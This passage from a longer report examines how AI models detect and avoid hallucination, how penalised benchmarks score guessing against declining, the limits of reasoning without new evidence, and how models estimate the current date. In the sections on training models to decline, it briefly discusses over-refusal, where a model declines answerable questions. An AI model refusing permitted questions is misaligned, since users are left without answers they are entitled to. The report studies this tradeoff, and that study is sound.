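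In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar and colleagues measured how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated the entropy, which is how widely the model's probability was spread over the groups. The entropy is zero if all the answers agree and about 1.6 bits if three different answers are equally common. They grouped answers by meaning so that different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", wouldn't raise the entropy.

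Researchers usually score such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with about 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. That is useful, but it still misses many mistakes, such as popular misconceptions that a model has learned and repeats every time. Sampling also multiplies the computation, which matters on a phone or a Raspberry Pi.

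A probe takes less computation because it can run during a single attempt. It is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, using answers they have already marked right or wrong. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used one to separate true from false sentences with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model. However, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) found that probes trained to detect errors on one set of questions often failed on others. A probe may partly learn to recognize hard trivia questions, which would be little help when a crew member asks about engine parts.

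In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind guessing and declining. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many features that are easier to interpret. In Google's Gemma 2 models they found "known" features, which became active on names the model could recall facts about, and "unknown" features, which became active on names it couldn't. The same features worked for athletes, films, cities and songs. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat model refuse questions about people it had learned about, and strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about people who didn't exist. The features were found in the base model, so post-training seems to have reused a distinction that was already there.

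Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default. When the model reads "Michael Jordan", features for familiar names suppress these default features, and the model answers that Jordan played basketball. When it reads the invented name "Michael Batkin", the default features stay active and the model declines to answer.

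The mechanism seems to go wrong because familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether the model can recall the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Apparently, his name was familiar enough to switch off the default of declining to answer, but the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

Anthropic's evidence consists of case studies, so it doesn't give a rate at which these features predict errors. Ferrando and colleagues did measure prediction, using separate features that seemed to represent uncertainty about the answer, and got an AUROC of roughly 0.7. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models and questions differ, but the signals measured are all better than chance and well short of reliable. A system that declined to answer based on any one of them would withhold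 many correct answers and still give many wrong ones.

### AA-Omniscience

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) present a test that penalizes errors, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without looking anything up. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and state that declining is better than being wrong.

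Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" is not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses in these four groups, then

- net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
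- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all questions. In November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about half of all the questions. It did so despite an instruction to decline when unsure, which shows that asking a model not to guess is not enough to prevent guessing.

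A model that declines every question gets a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. A zero would have put it fourth of 36 models in that first round, because only three scored higher, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. By September 2026, less than a year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 on the original questions, a large improvement in closed-book reliability.

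In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, both at maximum effort. The published and secret questions gave almost identical rankings of 86 models, which is some reassurance that developers hadn't simply trained on the published ones.

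The three measures let us estimate how often two of these models answered wrongly and how often they declined or gave a partial answer. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54. If *c* is its percentage of correct answers, then c − 0.11(100 − c) = 54, which gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. It declined or partly answered the remaining questions, which were more than a third of the total.

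The same responses can be scored with other penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than the other model and scores nine points higher when wrong answers carry no penalty. The two are level when the penalty for a wrong answer is about half the credit for a right one. With a penalty of 3, which suits someone who wants answers only at 75% confidence or better, Fable's errors cancel nearly all the credit for its correct answers. This comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody told the model the penalty would be that high. If told the threshold, it might decline more often and keep a better score, but the existing results can't show whether it would.

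A low hallucination rate also has to be read alongside accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rate, at 4%, but it didn't reach the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. By contrast, Claude Fable 5 came first on accuracy and net score on the older questions but fifteenth on avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI.

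Newer models have since overtaken Claude Fable 5.1 on accuracy. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second. As the table shows, the most accurate model may not rank first once errors count.

### Error rates with and without search

AA-Omniscience tests models only without search. Measuring how much worse a model does in isolation requires asking it the same questions with search on and off. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports this comparison because ChatGPT searches by default, while many developers use the models without search.

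The test used prompts from two public benchmarks, one asking for detailed answers about objects and concepts and the other for biographies of notable people. A second model split each response into factual claims and checked them on the web. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 with thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as its predecessor, o3, in both settings.

GPT-5's advantage was the same with and without search, which suggests that its improvement didn't come only from searching better. But the size of that advantage doesn't show how much either model gained from search. If search cut both models' errors by nine tenths, GPT-5's advantage would still be fivefold in both settings.

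OpenAI's other figures can't fill this gap. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of the thinking model's claims were wrong in ordinary ChatGPT conversations with browsing on, compared with 12.7% for o3. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without the web, the same model got 40% wrong and o3 got 46% wrong. Most of the difference between 4.5% and 40% could come from the questions, since SimpleQA is deliberately hard and people ask ChatGPT many easy questions. The units also differ, because a response to an ordinary request may contain seven correct claims and one false one, whereas a SimpleQA answer is a single claim.

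The automatic checking is also imperfect. People who assessed the same claims from ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI agreed with the grading model 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grading model had usually caught errors the people missed.

Two later reports, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describe tests on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, but don't separate results with search from results without it. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show progress on difficult conversations, but they don't measure how a model performs when it has just lost its connection.

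Kalai and colleagues point out that models with search still have an incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong grading favours giving an answer over admitting uncertainty. Das and Srivastava suggest treating whatever a model can retrieve as an addition to its training data. On that view, a model that loses its connection has fewer statements it can safely repeat, so it should decline to answer more often.

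### Training models to decline

The clearest published example of trading correct answers for fewer errors comes from two of OpenAI's smaller models. On SimpleQA without web access, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined about 1%. Its successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The newer model would rank lower on accuracy alone, but if a correct answer adds a point, an error subtracts one and declining counts as zero, it scores −4 per 100 questions, compared with −51 for o4-mini.

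That comparison shows that most of o4-mini's answers to these questions were guesses of very little value. It doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to decline, because the two models differ in many ways. The larger GPT-5-thinking differed far less from o3. It was right on 55% of the questions and declined about 5%, while o3 was right on 54% and declined almost none.

OpenAI also rewarded GPT-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't finish tasks with broken tools or missing inputs. The model improved greatly on tests resembling that training, but the improvement carried over only partly to other questions. On AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that are unanswerable, underspecified or based on a false premise, the model declined in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

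Researchers have also built the penalty into training. *TruthRL* (Wei et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. By the scoring rule above, these rewards teach a model to answer when it is more than 50% sure. Compared with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, this method cut hallucinations by 28.9% across four sets of questions. Such training can make a model decline too often, because declining is easier to learn than telling a reliable memory from an unreliable one.

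The gains don't always last from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions less often than Claude Mythos 5. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower.

An unnecessary refusal also does more harm when a system is cut off. A connected assistant can run a search when it is unsure, so the user still gets an answer. On the ship, a refusal leaves the crew member with only the advice to ask someone else, and there may be nobody to ask. This is a reason to lower the confidence required for answering offline, at least for harmless questions.

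A model can leave that choice to its users by stating how confident it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a confidence *q* along with each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between *q* and that result. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the model does best by reporting *q* = *p*, which earns *p*² on average. This average rises with *p*, so the model still benefits from giving its most likely answer. The training made the stated confidence much more accurate without lowering the share of correct answers. The ship's operator could then show any answer above 50% confidence for a quiz but require 95% for a medical question.

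## What reasoning can add without new evidence

Before a model guesses or declines to answer, it can reason for longer about the information it already has. Sometimes this is enough, because that information can have implications the model hasn't yet worked out. But more reasoning can't replace an observation the model never received, and a theorem from information theory makes that limit exact.

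### Why processing can't create evidence

Let *F* be the fact in question and *K* everything the system holds, meaning its parameters and its context. Let *T(K)* be whatever the system works out from *K*, from a one-word answer to a million words of reasoning. The mutual information I(F; K) is the average number of bits by which knowing *K* reduces uncertainty about *F*. The data-processing inequality is

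I(F; T(K)) ≤ I(F; K)

The output of a computation can't contain more information about a fact *F* than its input *K* did. This holds whenever *F* can influence the output only through *K*, which is what it means for a system to be cut off. It holds even if the computation includes random choices, as long as they are independent of *F*.

Suppose someone in another room tosses three coins and sends the ship's assistant a note saying that the first coin landed heads and the second landed the same way. The assistant can work out that the second coin landed heads, which the note doesn't state directly. The note removed one bit of uncertainty about the second coin, and reasoning made that bit explicit. But the note contains no information about the third coin, so I(F; K) is zero and I(F; T(K)) must be zero too. However long the assistant reasons about the third coin, its guess will be right only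 half the time.

The inequality ignores the cost of computation. The product of two large primes determines both of them, so by this measure anyone who has the product has full information about the primes. Finding them may still take more computing time than anyone has. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes a similar difficulty, "computational irreducibility", in which even someone who knows all the rules of a system may have to apply them step by step to find out what it will do. So an isolated system can learn a lot, in the everyday sense, by reasoning. It also learns in this sense when its reasoning cues a stored memory, although the fact was in its parameters from the start.

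### Proofs and proof checkers

Isolation limits an AI system least in mathematics, because the answers follow from premises the system can store. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that all the "non-trivial" points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. The positions of these points are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians needed a derivation to settle the hypothesis, not a new observation, because the axioms and definitions already determined the answer.

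On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel checks for gaps using basic logical axioms. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland confirmed that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

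A proof checker helps an isolated model by catching its errors. If a model writes a hundred faulty proofs and one sound one, the checker can pick out the sound one without a mathematician's help. But the checker adds no facts about the world, and it can't verify that a formal statement means what people intended, so a model could prove an easier statement by mistake and still pass. According to unwire.hk, the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore also confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics.

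The proof doesn't show what a model can do in isolation, because Alpöge worked alongside Claude and none of these three news reports specifies whether the model could search the literature. The finished argument, however, needs no outside source and depends directly only on Mathlib.

Physics is different because many consistent theories describe universes that don't exist. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), written by a theoretical physicist, gives the example of string theory and loop quantum gravity. Both are mathematical frameworks, and physicists lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. If two theories fit all the existing data equally well, thinking harder about the data won't reveal which is true, though it might reveal a contradiction in one of them or a new prediction that an experiment could test.

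A physics problem is much more like mathematics when its premises are given. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in areas such as quantum mechanics and cosmology. Some of its answers differed from the experts' solutions, and when the researchers rechecked the steps, they found small mistakes in some of their calculations.

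### When a model rechecks its own work

Most questions don't come with a proof checker, so an isolated model has to judge its own answers. Huang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback. Some earlier successes had depended on telling the model whether its first answer was wrong, which is new information.

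Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from 2025 and 2026 in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer without tools or hints, and then gave a revised one. One set of questions came from SAT, a classic logic problem in which the model must find yes-or-no choices that satisfy every condition in a formula. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check by substituting the choices into the formula. Another set came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, here in multiple-choice form.

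| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | Expert questions, first answer | Expert questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on SAT, 2.5 on expert questions) | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

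The 2023 conclusion is therefore too broad for newer models. On SAT, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. The gains on expert questions were smaller, and only two of the five were statistically significant.

The models also changed more answers than the small net gains suggest. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 11% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. Only 11% had been right at first, so it lost about three quarters of its right answers. This looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes, and many of the answers that were right at first may have been lucky.

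Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easily someone could verify answers in each part of a varied reasoning test. Revision tended to help more where answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). However, they didn't compare revision with using the same computation for several fresh attempts, so some of the benefit may come just from trying twice. The strongest model gained least, perhaps because it already checks its work while reasoning, or because it had less room to improve.

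*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains from correction both with and without authoritative outside references, but the results were steadier with them. An isolated model that rechecks a half-remembered date can only check it against the same memory.

### How an early error spreads

A language model treats what it has already written as part of its context, so a false statement near the start can affect what follows. Suppose a crew member asks how many primes lie between 90 and 100, and the assistant begins by writing that 91 is prime. It then correctly finds 97 and answers "two". It counted correctly, but the answer is wrong because 91 is 7 × 13.

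If each step introduces an error with probability *e*, and the model never recovers from one, the chance of getting through *n* steps without an error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

By this calculation, a chain of reasoning with a 1% error rate per step has about a 37% chance of containing no errors after 100 steps, and almost no chance after 1,000.

But models do recover. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' mathematical reasoning and found that the models could get back on track, sometimes without acknowledging the mistake. Even models without special training in reasoning could do this. If a model that has gone wrong has a chance *r* of putting itself right at each step, then over a long chain it will be in error for a fraction of the time equal to

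e / (e + r)

If each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error (*e*) and a 10% chance of correcting an existing one (*r*), the chance that the reasoning is wrong levels off at about 9%, however long the chain. This is a simplification, since some mistakes are harder to undo than others, but it explains why long chains of reasoning can work. A proof checker that rejects every faulty step brings *r* close to one, which is part of why a proof can run to millions of lines.

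The assistant's chance of correcting an error depends on what kind it is. It can catch its mistake about 91 by dividing. But if it gives the wrong name for a ship's first captain and then writes a paragraph about that person's career, every sentence may agree with the mistake. Rereading the paragraph won't help unless the model has stored something that conflicts with the name. Gekhman and colleagues found that false facts in a model's thinking are associated with more wrong answers, and a long, coherent passage can make such a fact look better supported than it is.

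### A model as its own search engine

Some researchers have tried to get more from a model's memory by having it imitate a search. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-search. The model writes a search query, then writes the results a search engine might return, and reasons from them to an answer. No real search takes place, so the results contain only what the model could already produce.

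They first measured how often at least one of many attempts was right. With 1,024 attempts per question, Llama 3.1 8B reached 87.2% on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts. That was 2.5 times its single-attempt score. On TriviaQA it reached 81.2%, almost the same score as a model nearly nine times its size.

These scores overstate what an isolated system could achieve, because someone with the answer key has to pick out the right attempt. They also overstate what the model knows. If a question has only a few dozen plausible answers, a thousand varied guesses may well include the right one. Taking each model's most common answer requires no key, but a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a fact. When the researchers used this method, extra attempts improved the results only marginally.

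More reflection didn't solve this. Fan and colleagues tried longer thinking, separate rounds of self-search, and adding "Wait, wait, wait" after each response to prompt a second look. None of these beat sampling more independent attempts with the same number of tokens. This fits the results on self-correction, since a model can't use calculation to test the facts it recalls for these questions.

Training helped much more. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and well-organised self-search. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on six question sets from 25.0% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 43.1%. A rival model trained to search scored 41.5% with access to Google. But a version of Llama trained on ordinary step-by-step reasoning, without self-search, reached 38.6%, so most of the gain came from the training and a smaller part from self-search.

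The training also used an answer key, which added new information to the model's parameters before the test. The test questions differed from the training questions, so the model probably learned mainly to use facts it already had. Most of the test questions came from Wikipedia-based datasets published between 2017 and 2022, so the model had probably learned the answers in pre-training.

Real search can supply facts that self-search misses, but a model still has to use them well. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 30.2% with self-search to 47.9% when the researchers replaced up to three of its invented results with real ones. Llama 3.1 8B, however, did slightly worse with one real result and considerably worse with up to three, apparently because it had trouble using outside text. Operators shouldn't present self-written results to users as though they came from a search, because that would be fabrication.

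In another experiment, small models were trained without an answer key. Llama 3.2 3B then answered 6.2% of the questions in BrowseComp, which are designed to require extensive web browsing. The researchers noticed that the smaller models tended to name a candidate first and then check whether it met all the requirements. This makes a memory question a little more like SAT, though the model still has to rely on its memory to check each requirement.

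### How much a few observations can reveal

A much more capable reasoner might find far more in the same evidence than people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued this in the 2008 essay *That Alien Message*. In the story, people on Earth receive a message from space one bit at a time. They notice that neighbouring groups of 32 bits are similar, as are groups 512 places apart, so they think they are looking at the rows of a picture. According to *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later summary, the main point is that Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but still very inefficiently by an absolute standard.

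One well-chosen bit can rule out half of a set of equally likely possibilities, so 30 such bits can single out one possibility among a billion. Scientists usually collect far more than 30 bits of data. The data-processing inequality limits how much a reasoner can extract from data, but it gives no reason to think people come close to that limit.

In the essay's best-known passage, Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, among its hypotheses by the third frame. Newtonian mechanics might still be its leading hypothesis. The blogger titotal opens a long critique by quoting this passage and asks whether such a deduction is possible.

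The amount of evidence in three frames is easy to work out for the apple's motion. If the apple is at heights y₁, y₂ and y₃ in frames separated by a time Δt, the only acceleration they give is

a = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / Δt²

Constant acceleration can fit any three heights, so the reasoner needs a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. It also needs the frame rate and the apple's distance or size to convert the result into metres per second squared. The rest of the image contains information such as how light falls on objects, but much of it has little to do with gravity.

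Three frames can't favour general relativity over Newton either. Bayes' rule for comparing the two theories, given the data *D*, is

P(GR | D) / P(Newton | D) = [P(D | GR) / P(D | Newton)] × [P(GR) / P(Newton)]

The two theories' predictions for a falling apple differ by less than one part in a billion at the Earth's surface. A webcam image is at most a few thousand pixels tall, so both theories predict the same pictures. The first ratio on the right is then 1, and seeing the apple fall doesn't change how strongly the reasoner prefers one theory over the other.

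The remaining dispute is about that starting preference. Critics point out that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write, so a reasoner that favours simple theories should favour it. Some defenders reply that general relativity follows naturally from deeper principles of quantum physics. But a reasoner would need a reason to adopt those principles, and people found them through many experiments.

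Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration. For a reasoner with unlimited computation this is almost trivially true, because even before it sees the first frame it can consider every theory it can write down. A real system has to choose which theories to examine, and three pictures of an apple give it little reason to choose general relativity. The claim is more convincing as a warning against assuming that human scientists extract everything from their data than as an estimate of what a machine could learn from a webcam.

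Current models can also learn to predict without finding the underlying law. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data from simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system, when one simple law would have covered them all.

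### Models that know nothing after 1913 or 1930

Researchers can test inference from limited evidence by training a model only on old text and asking it about later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed giving a model everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (El País, *El test de Einstein*, 2026). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for scientific breakthroughs in general.

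General relativity is a good example because some of the evidence for it was already available. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's theory gave this figure without any adjustment, as Science 2.0 explains. So a reasoner with no evidence from after 1911 could in principle have found the theory and a strong argument for it. But the theory also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, and checking this required observations of a solar eclipse, which were made in 1919.

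The attempts so far have mostly failed. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. According to 张, Hla gave the model descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but usually it only imitated the language of old physics texts.

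In January 2026, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argued that such failures have a deeper cause. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that it can't invent an explanation for which its training text offers no pattern. That May, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan said that it had introduced some small new abstractions. That counts against a sharp line between deriving and inventing, although the system also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

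Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, is the largest of these historical models whose makers have published details. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They then used the probability it gave to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events to measure how surprising the text was to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. When people asked talkie about the future, its answers expressed doubt that there would be a second world war and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

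The model did better when the context supplied what its training lacked. Its training text was all written before 1931 and so contained no Python, but it could write a few very simple Python programs after seeing examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood inverse functions. They also note that all its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples, and that similar models trained on the modern web did far better.

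Firm conclusions are hard to draw from either the failures or the successes. These models are small by current standards, and much of their training text comes from error-filled scans. In one experiment, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. A model may therefore fail to discover relativity because it is weak rather than because the evidence was lacking in 1911.

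A success could be equally misleading if the training text contained later knowledge, perhaps from a misdated book or a modern introduction to an old one. An earlier version of talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the current one has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their training text heavily by date and built a test of 2,344 historical events to measure their model's knowledge and check whether any of it came from after the cutoff. Any claim that a model has rediscovered relativity will need a similar check, because a single modern footnote could reveal the answer.

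## Estimating the date and allowing for stale knowledge

Talkie's picture of 2026, full of steamships and railways, is an extreme case of a problem all language models have, because people use them only after their knowledge cutoffs. The ship's assistant could read a clock and work out how much time had passed. An assistant without a clock has to estimate today's date before it can judge which of its facts may be out of date.

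Without other evidence of the date, a model tends to place the present near its training cutoff, because its most recent training text was written shortly before then and describes that time as the present. But people can use a model only after its developer has finished training it, so the actual date must be later than the cutoff.

### Why the cutoff itself can look too early

A model may also misjudge where its training text stops, because people go on writing about an event for years. Suppose, for illustration, that 63% of everything ever written about a given month exists after one year, and that the rest arrives at a steadily falling rate. The training data would then hold 86% of the eventual writing about a month two years before the cutoff, 39% for a month six months before it, and 8% for the last month. As a result, very little would seem to have happened in the final months.

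Real training data lean even further towards the past. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted years in the data for OLMo 2, an open model whose training text runs to 2023. In phrases of the form "In 2015", the most common year was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second.

Developers' own figures show that the last months of training data are thinly covered. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025, but its knowledge cutoff is February 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. Cheng and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge of a particular source actually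 reaches, so one model can have several effective cutoffs.

*LLMLagBench* looked for such dates with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4's performance dropped twice. The model declined to answer 29% of the questions about events before February 2023, 47% of those about events from then until December 2024, and 95% of those about later events. The developer's stated cutoff of January 2025 fits the second drop but does not reflect the first.

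Models can be much further off when asked for their cutoffs. Grok-4 gave November 2023, although its answers stayed good until late 2024. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its measured cutoff and almost three before the declared one. Thin coverage is unlikely to explain an error that large. Early versions of ChatGPT also gave September 2021 as their cutoff, so the model may be repeating a date that appears all over the web.

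Errors in the other direction are smaller. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff. The only firm limit on how recent that knowledge can be is the release date, since the parameters don't normally change after that.

### How far past the cutoff to guess

If a developer takes *L* months to release a model after its cutoff, and people then use it evenly over *D* months, the average moment of use is

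cutoff + L + D/2

If a model is released five months after its training cutoff and used for a year, the current date will be between five and 17 months after the cutoff, and 5 + 6 = 11 months after it on average. A model whose data end in June 2026 would be in use from December 2026 to November 2027. If asked for the year, it should answer 2027, which is 11 times as likely as 2026, even though its training data contain nothing written in 2027.

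Published dates provide a check on the five-month figure. The dates below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and its card for Gemini 3.8 Flash; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026); and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, model table and release reports.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap from the end of the cutoff month |
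|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 | 9–10 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | just over 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2026 (date of card) | 5–6 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2–3 months |
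| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 3–4 months |

A five-month gap is fairly long for models released in 2026, but only about half the actual gap for Gemini 3 Pro. With a two-month gap, like Fable 5.1's, the estimate falls to eight months after the cutoff, and 2027 is still twice as likely as 2026. The cutoff itself can also be unclear. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI crawled the web until about May 2026 and collected some data as late as August, after the stated cutoff.

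The year of use is the weaker assumption. It is reasonable enough for a hosted model. Anthropic has committed not to retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, a year after its release, and many customers switch to a newer model well before that, which makes the average date of use earlier. But a computer on a ship may run the same model until somebody replaces the computer. With three years of use, the estimate becomes 5 + 18 = 23 months, so the length of use matters far more here than a difference of a month or two in the release gap.

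All of this assumes that the model knows its cutoff. If it instead guesses the cutoff from where its knowledge fades, and guesses eight months too early, that adds eight months to the error in its estimate of the date. Stating the cutoff in the system prompt takes almost no effort and removes this part of the error.

An estimated date is useful because it says how much may have changed. For something that changes at no fixed time, once every *m* months on average, the chance of at least one change in *t* months is

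1 − e^(−t/m)

If a company changes its head every four years on average, there is about a 20% chance that the name in the model's parameters is out of date 11 months after the training cutoff, and about a 38% chance after 23 months. The name is still the best single answer at both points, but after 23 months it needs a clear warning, while the location of the company's headquarters might not.

### Verb tense and the stated year

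Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether models have any consistent idea of the current year, and did so in two ways. The first test never asks for the year. It gives a model the words "In 1960 there" and reads off the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" count as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. The researchers repeat this for each year from 1950 to 2050, and the model's implied current year is the first year *y* for which

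p_y(past) < p_y(present or future)

They ran the test on 13 base models with known training data. The implied year differed from the cutoff year by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months, compared with 2.71 years for Cheng and colleagues' Wikipedia method on the same models. Adding a month to the phrase, as in "In 2023 May there", reduced the average error to nine months, though one model was off by five years.

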